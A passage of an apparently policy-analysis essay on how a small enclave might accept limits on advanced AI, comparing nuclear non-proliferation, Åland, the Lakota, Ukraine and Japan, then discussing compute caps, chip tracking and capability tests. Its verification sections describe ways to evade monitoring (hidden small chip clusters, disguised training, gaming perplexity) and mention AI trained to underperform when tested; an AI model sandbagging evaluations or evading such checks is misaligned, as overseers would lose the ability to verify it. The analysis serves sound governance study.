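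North Korea used the NPT's withdrawal clause to leave in January 2003, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. It had joined the treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 it announced that it was leaving, then suspended the decision a day before the three-month notice period ended. A 1994 agreement froze its reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors, which the other side never finished. *The NPT at 35* (Williams and Wolfsthal, 2005) describes how the United States confronted North Korea in 2002 over a secret enrichment programme. When North Korea left the following January, it claimed that it owed only the one day of notice remaining from 1993.

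So a state could collect equipment and knowledge as a member and then leave with them, though the right to withdraw is much more useful to a state that can survive the reaction. The American government considered bombing the North Korean reactor in 1994, but a war could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. Iran's neighbours and the United States were evidently willing to run larger risks over Iran than the United States had in Korea.

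### An unequal bargain

The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Argentine diplomats called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. India made the charge more forcefully and never signed. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, an essay defending India's 1998 tests, the Indian minister Jaswant Singh argued that the nuclear powers couldn't treat the bomb as essential to their own security while telling India, which borders nuclear-armed China, to do without. He saw no reason why nuclear deterrence, if it worked for them, wouldn't also work for India.

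After India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear device in 1974, other countries restricted nuclear trade with it for decades. In 2008 the main exporting countries exempted India from their ban, even though it kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty. The exemption weakened the argument that members get something in return for restraint. It also suggests that a country's size affects how it is treated, since few governments wanted to keep a country of over a billion people out of the market.

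One reply to the charge of inequality is that many states have more to fear from their neighbours than from the superpowers. If two neighbours both build bombs, each has spent a lot of money and may be less safe. If neither builds one and inspectors can confirm it, both are better off, even though five distant countries keep theirs. Argentina and Brazil, which had rival nuclear programmes, moved towards such an arrangement in 1991 by setting up a joint agency to inspect each other. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. *A Broken Bargain?*, from the British nuclear disarmament research group BASIC, also describes the treaty as resting partly on shared security among states without nuclear weapons.

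The non-proliferation bargain shows that an unequal rule can benefit the weaker party, but not that the rule is fair. The weaker party benefits only if it has other weak parties to fear. A single enclave inside an AI civilisation would gain nothing from a limit on enclaves' AI, because the civilisation around it would keep its own. If there were hundreds of enclaves, each could gain a lot from a limit on the others.

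The nuclear states have done little recently to make the inequality look temporary. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and China is building up its own. At the NPT's review conference, which ended on 22 May, the five recognised nuclear states had a call for them to begin disarmament negotiations removed from the draft, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists other losses, including the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle anyone to keep the weapons indefinitely.

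Even the weakened draft failed, the third such failure in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a main obstacle was the line "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping it, but Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected facilities. In November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use.

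The treaty remains in force whatever a review conference does, and no member withdrew that May, as North Korea had earlier. Chatham House calls the treaty's record on proliferation impressive by historical standards. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear states that they were wrong to expect others to keep their promises regardless. Her warning carries some weight because other states could break those promises. Japan, for example, has the plutonium and the engineers to build a bomb fairly quickly if it decided to.

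### What would be different for an enclave

The treaty has probably stayed more tolerable than its text alone would make it because the states without nuclear weapons can change their minds. They outnumber the nuclear states by more than thirty to one, they can leave, and many could eventually build nuclear weapons. An enclave, by contrast, may be surrounded by the wider civilisation, with no one else to deal with, and may fall further behind it in ability every year. If the enclave announced its withdrawal from a development limit, the civilisation might treat the announcement itself as grounds for an attack. A right to renegotiate the terms on a fixed date would probably be more useful to the enclave than a right to leave.

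Many non-nuclear states also had protectors. Germany, Japan and South Korea went without the bomb while the United States promised to defend them, a stronger commitment than the assurances Ukraine received when it gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* lists national security as one of five explanations scholars offer for such choices, along with international pressure, global norms, benefits tied to the treaty and domestic politics. An enclave's only possible protector may be the civilisation it needs protection from. If that civilisation were split into factions, one of them could become the enclave's ally, but it might abandon the enclave when the factions made peace.

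Some of the technical lessons apply better to AI. The NPT's safeguards and the Iran deal both applied to materials that a state needs long before it has a weapon, and computing power could play a similar role for AI. The Iran deal also shows that a party can keep a limited amount of a technology while others still have enough time to respond if it breaks the limit.

Breakout time would be harder to preserve with AI. The work needed to enrich a kilogram of uranium follows from a formula and will be the same in a century, but the computing needed to build a given AI falls as methods improve. If a cap on chips gave an enclave a breakout time of a year, and the computing it needed halved annually, its breakout time would fall to about three weeks after four years, without the enclave cheating or buying any more chips. If the civilisation lowered the cap to compensate, the enclave would see each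 cut as a new demand.

Uranium is also heavy and impossible to copy. A state that wants 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% has to enrich it or steal it, and a theft leaves the previous owner 42 kilograms short. But someone could copy the weights of an advanced AI onto a small drive and carry them into an enclave, leaving the original in place. An enclave with enough computers to run the model could then skip the whole period in which inspectors expected to catch it.

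Another advantage of civilian nuclear power is that reactors can run on fuel that is useless in a bomb without further enrichment. The Emirates could give up enrichment and still have all the electricity it wanted. But advanced AI can also do AI research, so an enclave might not be able to get the full peaceful benefit from a version that was safe to hand over.

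## What happened to communities that gave up arms and kept self-government?

Nearly all members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept ordinary armies when they renounced nuclear weapons. An enclave without advanced AI might have no comparable defence, because its neighbours' AI could presumably overpower anything else it had. Communities that lived under other limits on their arms are therefore useful comparisons. The Åland Islands and Japan have done well under such limits. The Lakota lost their land, and soldiers later killed many of them. Ukraine gave up only its nuclear weapons and has needed its conventional forces.

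### Åland's demilitarisation

Åland consists of about 6,500 islands and rocks between Finland and Sweden, with some 30,000 mostly Swedish-speaking inhabitants. Sweden lost the islands to Russia, along with Finland, in 1809. Russia built a large fort there, which British and French forces destroyed during the Crimean War. In the peace settlement of 1856, Britain and France made Russia promise not to fortify or garrison the islands again, and none of the three consulted the islanders.

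When Finland became independent in 1917, most Åland Islanders wanted to rejoin Sweden. The dispute went to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, which decided in 1921 that Finland should keep the islands. *Why Norway and Finland Should Preserve Two of Europe's Most Important Demilitarized Zones* (Peifer, 2026) recounts that Sweden accepted this only reluctantly, after the League offered the Ålanders autonomy and protection for their culture. Ten states, not including Soviet Russia, also signed a convention that year. The convention bans military bases and installations on the islands and makes them neutral in wartime, according to SIPRI's *Åland in European security policy*. If anyone attacks the islands, Finland must defend that neutrality until the other signatories can step in.

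The islanders have their own parliament, which makes laws on schools, health care, policing and much else. Swedish is the only official language, outsiders can't freely buy land, and islanders don't have to do military service. Finland keeps control of foreign policy and most taxes, but it can't change the division of powers without the island parliament's consent.

Åland has not always stayed demilitarised. Russia fortified the islands during the First World War, and Finland sent troops there during the Second. Germany, which had signed the 1921 convention, planned to seize them in 1944 but dropped the plan. No state has invaded since 1921, so the signatories' willingness to defend Åland has never been tested. The League, which had guaranteed Åland's autonomy, dissolved in 1946. By then Finnish law protected the autonomy, and it survived.

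Russia, the country the islanders have most reason to fear, also has a consulate in their capital with the right to monitor demilitarisation. The Soviet Union obtained this right in a separate agreement in 1940, after a war with Finland. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, distrust of Russia has led Finns to question the arrangement.

The argument over Åland's status intensified after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Critics worry that Russian troops could take the undefended islands before Finnish forces arrive. Veronica Thörnroos, then the islands' premier, replied in The Local's *Ukraine war sparks debate on Swedish-speaking Åland Islands* (2022) that demilitarisation helped to stabilise the Baltic and that Finland would defend Åland "very quickly". Finland joined NATO in April 2023, and Monocle's *In the balance* (2023) reported that several MPs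 in the new governing coalition wanted to scrap demilitarisation, including Atte Kaleva, who complained of Åland's "freeriding".

The government has not followed them. Its foreign ministry holds that NATO membership leaves the islands' status unchanged and that the treaties don't conflict with the alliance's mutual-defence clause, according to The Northern Voices' *170 Years Without a Garrison*.

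Peifer, an American professor, also wants to keep the treaties. He argues that a garrison would add little to what Finnish forces can already do in the region. He adds that breaking the convention would give Russia a propaganda victory, and that small states need a reputation for keeping agreements because they can't rely on force alone. This is a good case for Finland, but it depends on Finland having capable forces close by. Åland has no garrison, but Finland's forces still protect it, and an enclave would need a similar protector.

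The debate was still going on in August 2026, when *Professor* (2026), in the island newspaper Nya Åland, noted that most contributors treated demilitarisation as a problem for Finland's defence. In September a retired officer, Juhani Pihlajamaa, called for Finland to close the Russian consulate (Demokraatti, *Evp-upseeri*, 2026). The consulate was still open in October and hoped to hear before Christmas who its next consul would be (Demokraatti, *Nya Åland*, 2026).

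### How the Army disarmed the Lakota

The Lakota, the western branch of the Sioux, won their best treaty by force of arms. In the war of 1866–67 they drove the US Army out of the Powder River country, and a treaty of 1868 closed its forts there. The treaty also recognised a reservation covering what is now western South Dakota, including the Black Hills, and let the Lakota keep hunting grounds further west. The government could buy reservation land only if three-quarters of the adult men signed.

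Then prospectors found gold in the Black Hills. ABA Journal's *Aug. 15, 1876* describes the government's offer of $6 million for the territory or $400,000 a year for the mineral rights. The Lakota asked for $70 million, and talks ended. The government withdrew the Lakota's right to hunt outside the reservation, and war broke out again. In June 1876 the Lakota and their allies destroyed George Custer's force at the Little Bighorn. Seven weeks later Congress passed an act, later known as "Sell or Starve", that stopped the Lakota's rations until they gave up the hills.

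General Philip Sheridan, who commanded the Army in the region, decided to take the horses and guns of the people living at the agencies, the government posts that issued rations. According to Blome (2013), in *The Emergence of Operational Art in the Great Sioux War 1876-1877*, he did so because men from the agencies rode out each summer to join the bands living off the reservation, and they needed horses and rifles both to hunt buffalo and to fight. "A Sioux on foot is a Sioux no longer," Sheridan wrote. Blome counts more than 15,000 people affected in October 1876 alone, although General George Crook disobeyed orders and left one agency armed so that he could recruit scouts there. According to Time, the Army seized 8,567 ponies that autumn and winter.

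The agreement did not protect the bands that signed it. Chiefs at the Standing Rock agency signed away the Black Hills on 11 October 1876, and chiefs at Cheyenne River did so on 16 October. Soldiers disarmed both agencies between 18 and 26 October. The chief Red Cloud and his people had signed in September, and a government inspector wrote that they had kept the peace, but cavalry surrounded their camp on the night of 22–23 October. The Army took 705 ponies from Red Cloud's band and a neighbouring one, gave away 24 and sold the rest for about $6 each, according to *Letter from the Secretary of the Interior*, a set of papers that Interior Secretary Teller sent to the Senate in 1883. Officials found no record that either band had received any of the money. Red Cloud came to Washington that year to ask for compensation, and told Teller that he had sold the government land and "they never kept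 their promises". Congress voted compensation of $40 a pony in 1889.

The chiefs signed before the soldiers came for the horses, so disarmament can't have made them sign. The threat of hunger was probably the main reason. But disarmament left them unable to go back on the deal, because their people could no longer hunt and had to live on rations. The agreement, which the U.S. Congress ratified in February 1877, made the rations depend on "full compliance" with every obligation. Once the government had provided schools, children aged 6 to 14 who didn't attend would get no food. Where the land was suitable for farming, only people who worked, and their families, would be fed, apart from the old and the sick. An enclave faces a similar risk, because AI, like a horse, is useful for both war and earning a living. A limit that removes both uses leaves the community dependent on whoever supplies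 the replacement.

The same act promised that the United States would protect every individual's "rights of property, person, and life", but the Lakota had nobody to appeal to if it failed to do so. ABA Journal reports that only about a tenth of the men had signed, far short of the three-quarters the 1868 treaty required, and Congress ratified the agreement anyway. Chiefs could still petition Washington, but federal law now applied on the reservation and a federal agent controlled the food. In 1889 Congress broke up what remained of the reservation into smaller ones and opened about nine million acres to settlers.

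The killing at Wounded Knee followed a year later. A new religious movement, the Ghost Dance, had alarmed officials, who sent in troops. On 28 December 1890 soldiers intercepted a band led by Big Foot, and the next morning Colonel James Forsyth ordered it to surrender its weapons. EBSCO's *Wounded Knee Massacre* describes how the soldiers stacked the guns, suspected that more were hidden, and began searching the tipis. A shot went off, apparently as soldiers struggled with a man over his rifle, and the troops opened fire with rifles and rapid-firing cannon. The historian Grua writes that they killed more than 200 men, women and children, and that 25 cavalrymen also died. Smithsonian Magazine's *On This Day in 1890, the U.S. Army Killed Nearly 300 Lakota* gives other estimates of the Lakota dead, ranging from 150 to 300.

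Most of Big Foot's people had handed over their guns before the shooting started. The trouble began when soldiers who didn't believe they had surrendered them all searched for the rest. The massacre shows how dangerous a search can be when one side has all the force and each side expects the worst of the other. It doesn't prove that keeping arms would have saved the Lakota, who would have been badly outgunned even with every rifle they owned.

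In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the act of 1877 had taken the Black Hills and that the government therefore owed fair compensation, as Encyclopedia of the Great Plains' *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (2004) explains. The tribes refused the award of about $105 million ($17.1 million plus interest) because they want the land back. Even this hearing required the stronger party's consent, since an earlier claim had failed and the courts could not reconsider it until Congress passed a law in 1978. The Lakota tribes now have their own councils, courts and police, though Congress can still override them.

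### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads, the third-largest arsenal in the world. The arsenal, which it later gave up, was a possible deterrent that Ukraine could not yet use. Ukraine had custody of the weapons, and the troops who guarded them were on its soil, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine might have been able to block a launch, but it could not have ordered one until its engineers got around the locks, which would probably have taken many months. It had a large missile factory but no plant for making or refurbishing warheads, so its warheads would eventually have worn out.

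Russia and the United States both wanted the warheads moved to Russia. In return Ukraine received fuel for its nuclear power stations, relief on its debts to Russia, American money for dismantling the missiles, and the Budapest Memorandum, signed in December 1994. The last warhead left in 1996.

In the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), Russia, Britain and the United States made six short commitments. They would respect Ukraine's existing borders, refrain from threatening or using force against it, and refrain from economic coercion. They would not use nuclear weapons against it, except in response to an attack it made together with a nuclear power. They would seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and they would consult if a question arose about these commitments.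 None of the three promised to defend Ukraine. A conventional invasion did not trigger the Security Council commitment, and Russia could veto Council action in any case.

The English version has "assurances" in its title, while the equally authentic Ukrainian and Russian versions use the word for "guarantees". American negotiators insisted on the weaker English term because "guarantees" might have sounded like the US promise to defend its NATO allies.

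Euromaidan Press' *The Budapest Memorandum* (2014) points out that the promises Ukraine's leaders cared about most, on borders and economic pressure, largely repeated the signatories' existing obligations under the UN Charter and the 1975 Helsinki agreement. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Trashes US-Russian-British Memorandum on Ukraine* objects that no parliament ratified the memorandum and that it has no mechanism for carrying out its assurances. Ratification alone would not have helped much, since Russia and Ukraine did ratify a friendship treaty in the late 1990s that confirmed the same borders, and it was in force when Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

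Ukraine called for consultations that March, and Russia refused to take part. In 2022 Russia invaded on a much larger scale. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and sent weapons and money, but no troops to fight. This was more than the memorandum required but less than many Ukrainians thought they had been promised. France and China had also given assurances, in separate documents, according to Polskie Radio (2025), but written assurances from five powers didn't deter Russia.

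We can't tell whether Ukraine would have been safer if it had tried to keep nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that it should keep a nuclear deterrent because Russia might one day try to reconquer it, and the invasion makes that warning look prescient. But trying to take control of the warheads would have brought pressure from both Moscow and Washington while Ukraine's economy was collapsing, and Russia might have attacked before the work was finished, in a preventive war of the kind Goldstein describes.

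Ukraine remained fully sovereign, and the Budapest Memorandum, under which it gave up its nuclear weapons, didn't limit its conventional forces. Those forces kept Russia from taking Kyiv in 2022. An equivalent arrangement would ban the most dangerous AI but leave the enclave enough weaker technology to inflict heavy losses on an invader.

### Japan's Article 9

After Japan surrendered in 1945, the American occupiers wanted to make sure it could not start another war. General Douglas MacArthur's staff drafted a new constitution in about a week in February 1946. Article 9 renounces war and the use of force to settle international disputes, and forbids Japan to keep land, sea or air forces. MacArthur's notes had ruled out war even in self-defence, but his staff left that out. MacArthur later said the idea of renouncing war came from the prime minister, Shidehara Kijuro, but historians still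 disagree about who thought of it.

The United States soon wanted Japan to rearm. When the Korean War began in 1950, MacArthur moved American troops from Japan to Korea and told the Japanese government to set up a police reserve of 75,000 men to replace them. American officials then pressed for an army of over 300,000. Yoshida Shigeru, the prime minister, refused, citing Article 9, which the Americans had drafted, and a public that was sick of war. He preferred to spend the money on rebuilding the economy. Richard Nixon, then vice-president, said in Tokyo in 1953 that the United States had made a mistake in 1946. The next year Japan turned the reserve and its successors into the Self-Defense Forces, at about half the strength American officials had wanted.

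Article 9 has never changed. An amendment needs two-thirds of each house of parliament and then a majority in a referendum. Governments have instead reinterpreted it, holding that Japan may keep the minimum force it needs to defend itself. In 2014 the cabinet decided that this could include helping an ally under attack if Japan's own survival was at risk, and parliament passed laws allowing this in 2015 despite large protests. In 2022 the government planned to raise defence spending to 2% of GDP by 2027 and to buy missiles that could hit bases in an enemy's territory. The prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, brought the spending target forward in 2025. The US government welcomed these changes, but Japan was also responding to China's military growth and North Korea's missiles.

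Japan has governed itself since the occupation ended in 1952, and nobody has attacked it. In return for protection, it has hosted American bases. A security treaty signed in 1951 let American forces stay but did not clearly oblige them to defend Japan. The two countries added that obligation in 1960. The burden of hosting the bases falls mainly on the southern islands of Okinawa, which the United States ruled until 1972. Okinawa has under 1% of Japan's land but about 70% of the area that American forces use exclusively. In a 2019 referendum, about 72% of Okinawan voters opposed a new base at Henoko, but the national government kept building it. An enclave could likewise keep its self-government but make one district bear the burden of its protection.

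### Comparing the guarantees

| Case | Who stood behind the terms | What the territory was worth to the stronger party | Who could reopen the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Åland | Ten signatories and the League, with Russia under a separate agreement | A position commanding the northern Baltic | Finland and the other treaty parties, but not the islanders |
| Lakota | Only the United States, which was also the threat | Gold and farmland | In practice, only Congress |
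| Ukraine | Three signatories, one of which later invaded | To Russia, a naval base, a large population and a former part of its empire | Ukraine could legally leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the warheads had gone |
| Japan | The United States | Bases close to the Soviet Union, China and Korea | Japan, by reinterpretation or amendment |

What the guarantors wanted seems to matter more than how many there were. Japan did well with one guarantor, while Ukraine was invaded despite having three. The United States had a lasting reason to defend Japan because it continued to need its bases there. States around the Baltic had a lasting reason to keep rivals' guns off Åland. The Americans and British mainly wanted the warheads out of Ukraine, and they had achieved that by the end of 1996. The Lakota gave up their horses and land to the same government that was supposed to protect them, and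 it could then take anything else it needed from them.

All four territories were valuable to someone stronger, though that did not always put them in danger. The United States could use Japan's harbours and airfields while the Japanese went on living there and running the country. Åland is useful to its neighbours mainly as a place where nobody else has a base. But the US government wanted to give Lakota land to settlers, and Russia wanted to rule the parts of Ukraine it seized. An enclave sitting on matter and energy that the surrounding civilisation wanted to use up would be more like the Lakota, whatever its treaty promised.

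Four cases can't establish these explanations. Just three yes-or-no features (several guarantors, high value, a limit that can be reopened) make eight combinations, and four cases can cover at most half of them. These four are also famous, partly because they turned out so well or so badly, and different cases would give a different impression. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still a democracy. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands kept their law against killing when Māori invaders arrived in 1835, and the invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest.

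These few cases can refute sweeping claims, but they can't establish how often an enclave would be safe. Åland and Japan show that a community can accept strict limits on its arms and govern itself for generations. Written assurances from great powers may not prevent an invasion, even when the likely attacker is one of those powers, as Ukraine shows. None of these communities faced a neighbour that was pulling further ahead of it every year.

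Being able to revisit the limits on its arms probably helped Japan, which kept its factories and engineers and could rearm gradually as its neighbours changed. The Lakota couldn't replace their horses without money, or feed themselves while they tried. Åland suggests that a community can also manage without the power to revisit such limits, at least while it likes them. Its parliament can block changes to its autonomy, but Finland and the other signatories could agree to put troops there without asking the islanders.

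## Where could the limit be drawn, and how would it be checked?

An enclave and its neighbours would first have to agree on what inspectors should look at, because AI research isn't visible from outside the way a fort on Åland would be. They could measure the computing used in training, count chips, test what finished systems can do, look for AI that improves itself, or restrict research.

The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. Under this draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop everyone, including themselves, from building superintelligence until it is safe. An enclave's limit would bind only the enclave, but inspectors would face many of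 the same problems.

### Computing power and chips

Training an AI takes a vast number of additions and multiplications, which engineers count as floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues propose limiting the number of these operations. They would rather limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without a report |
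| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors see the code and data first, must approve in writing, and can have the run paused |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Holding chips equal to more than 16 H100s | Allowed only at a declared site open to inspection |

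The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. A hobbyist could therefore own a few without being able to train a large model in a reasonable time.

Each country would have 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared sites and submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

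*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes two tests from nuclear inspection, whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. To check that it is correct, inspectors visit the declared site and find out what the chips are doing. This is hard because, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, permitted and forbidden computations leave no distinguishing physical traces. The MIRI draft relies on indirect signs such as power use, heat and network traffic. Operators would also declare what each chip had done, and officials could rerun the declared jobs to see whether the results matched. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so a site with slow cables between its chips can use AI but not train it. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a site was doing, the site would have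 to switch off.

To check that a declaration is complete, inspectors have to rule out undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. But at the speed they assume, 100 hidden chips would reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. At the earlier figure of 10 kilowatts for eight chips, those 100 chips would draw about as much electricity as a hundred homes, which could easily go unnoticed in a town of 10,000 people.

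People could also evade the rule by spreading chips across many small sites or by disguising training as ordinary use. To counter this, the draft offers informers protection from retaliation and asylum abroad. It also allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and the country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. Twenty inspections are few for China, but in a small enclave they could mean a search every two or three weeks.

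*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that checking many such agreements is probably feasible, even soon, given political will and some cooperation from the countries concerned. The main difficulties it lists include training spread over many places, better algorithms, and chip owners who disguise their work.

An enclave should be easier to check than a large country. It is unlikely to have a chip industry, so its neighbours could count the chips that cross the border. But *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track AI chips, leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and doesn't assess objections based on sovereignty. Both omissions matter because an enclave's homes would be full of ordinary computers, and the enclave would exist in order to be sovereign.

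The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a similar system in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). The hardware would report how much computing it did to its custodian and to an international agency, and the participating countries would agree on legal limits. Aguirre would have the agency oversee the running of AI as well as its training, whereas the MIRI draft mostly leaves people free to run the models they already have. For an enclave, a limit on running AI could matter more than a limit on training, because ten thousand copies of an existing system might do more harm than one new system, and a cap on training wouldn't restrict those copies.

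### Why a fixed cap decays

A fixed cap on computing weakens as fast as methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many AI tests on a single scale and estimates how much of the improvement in models came from better methods rather than more computing. Its central estimate is that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of six each year.

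If that continues for five years, a training run of fixed size will do what would have taken 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776 times as much computing at the start. To keep the enclave at the same level of ability, the civilisation would have to lower a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.3 × 10²⁰. A single H100 could do that much computing in a day and a half, and a good gaming computer might need a week or two.

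The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues calculated the effect of computing from three generations of Meta's Llama models, and the results ranged from no yearly gain to a fiftyfold one. They also assumed that better methods help small and large training runs equally, because they had too little data to test this.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) did test it. Earlier research had estimated that better methods made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of that period, added published estimates for those they couldn't test, and accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold at that scale. The largest gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer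 needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach one level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding one. Its advantage therefore grows with the size of the run, so a small developer gets much less from it.

The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s would need, after five years of progress, to match a run that took them two years at the start. That time depends heavily on the rate of progress.

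| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | What a fixed run is worth after five years | Time needed by 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 times | Gundlach and colleagues' figure for very small runs, about twentyfold in ten years | 4.5 times as much computing | 5 months |
| 2.1 times | Their extrapolation for models that grew every year | 41 times | 18 days |
| 3 times | The older estimate that the MIRI draft uses | 243 times | 3 days |
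| 6 times | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 7,776 times | 2¼ hours |

The slow rate in the first row applies to runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the MIRI draft's ban begins at a hundred million times that. For runs of about 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can do in a week, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of more than 3,000-fold. The slow rate would therefore keep a cap effective only if the cap were extremely low.

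The slow rate also might not last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress so far has favoured large runs, but suggests that researchers facing a lasting shortage of computing might learn to make better use of small ones. A capped enclave would have a strong reason to do this. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that AI companies probably compare each new method with a fairly recent one, at a similar scale. If so, growth in computing has inflated their measured gains only slightly. Gundlach and colleagues, however, suggest that people who can't do large runs may never discover which methods work well at large scale, so a cap might slow the progress that would make it less effective.

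*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, though he still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

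That is a hundred times the MIRI draft's cap, so the draft would still have banned the larger of these models. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a run at the cap would do the work of a 10²⁶ run in about two and a half years. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user calls Kaplan's figure very bad news for agreements that depend on checking computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶, and that the important question is how much computing the dangerous abilities require. Nobody knows the answer, for an enclave or anywhere else, and it would change as methods improved.

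An enclave's cap can become less effective even if nobody inside does any research, because better methods could arrive from the surrounding civilisation, where AI systems may discover them much faster than people do now. Plan A, the proposal for slowing AI by agreement, would make such discoveries public. A civilisation that published its methods would have to keep tightening the enclave's cap as they improved. It could avoid some of this by keeping them secret.

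The alternative is to lower the cap on a schedule or whenever someone decides it is necessary. Aguirre would let the international agency do this. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but only for 30 days. The United States and China would have to approve any longer change, and other countries could comment but not vote. An enclave with no vote might have its allowance cut every year based on research it wasn't allowed to read.

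### Testing what an AI can do

A cap on ability wouldn't weaken in this way, because a dangerous system would break the rule however little computing power it took. But inspectors would need a good way to measure ability. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Kaplan recounts that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits based partly on this figure.

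Pretraining loss is easy to measure but captures only the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining loss would have treated the two models alike.

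Developers can also manipulate the perplexity figure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, by Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), gives the example of a model that is extremely capable but never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict normal text badly, and so appear weaker than it was. They still think the measure would be useful alongside others.

Inspectors could instead set the AI a range of practical tasks, such as programming or biology problems. A single overall score can mislead them, because a system that is mediocre overall might be excellent at designing pathogens. The builders might also train the AI to do badly when it recognises a test. Even when developers cooperate, it is hard to design tests that keep up with AI's progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November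 2026) that the abilities AI needs for AI research were getting harder to measure.

A more basic problem is that inspectors can test a system only once it exists, and by then the enclave has it. A cap on ability would work best as a second check on systems that a computing cap had let through. The MIRI draft uses tests this way, to find out whether its thresholds are still low enough.

### Detecting AI that improves itself

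To enforce a ban on self-improving AI, inspectors would have to find out whether people or AI systems were doing the AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power among different uses.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to check the last of these. A company would log every job with the chip-hours it used, the model and data involved, and the user who started it, then sort the jobs into research that makes AI more capable and everything else. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version is too easy to cheat to be used for verifying a slowdown, but they think extra audits could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to show that a large company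 has moved most of its chips to other work. A total ban would be harder to verify, because the forbidden research might be small enough to fall within the error.

Inspectors could also look for a sudden acceleration in test results. Ho and colleagues tested a method for this on simulated data, and it usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. But when there was no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. An enclave would want that written into its agreement, since its neighbours might otherwise treat a false alarm as proof of a real acceleration.

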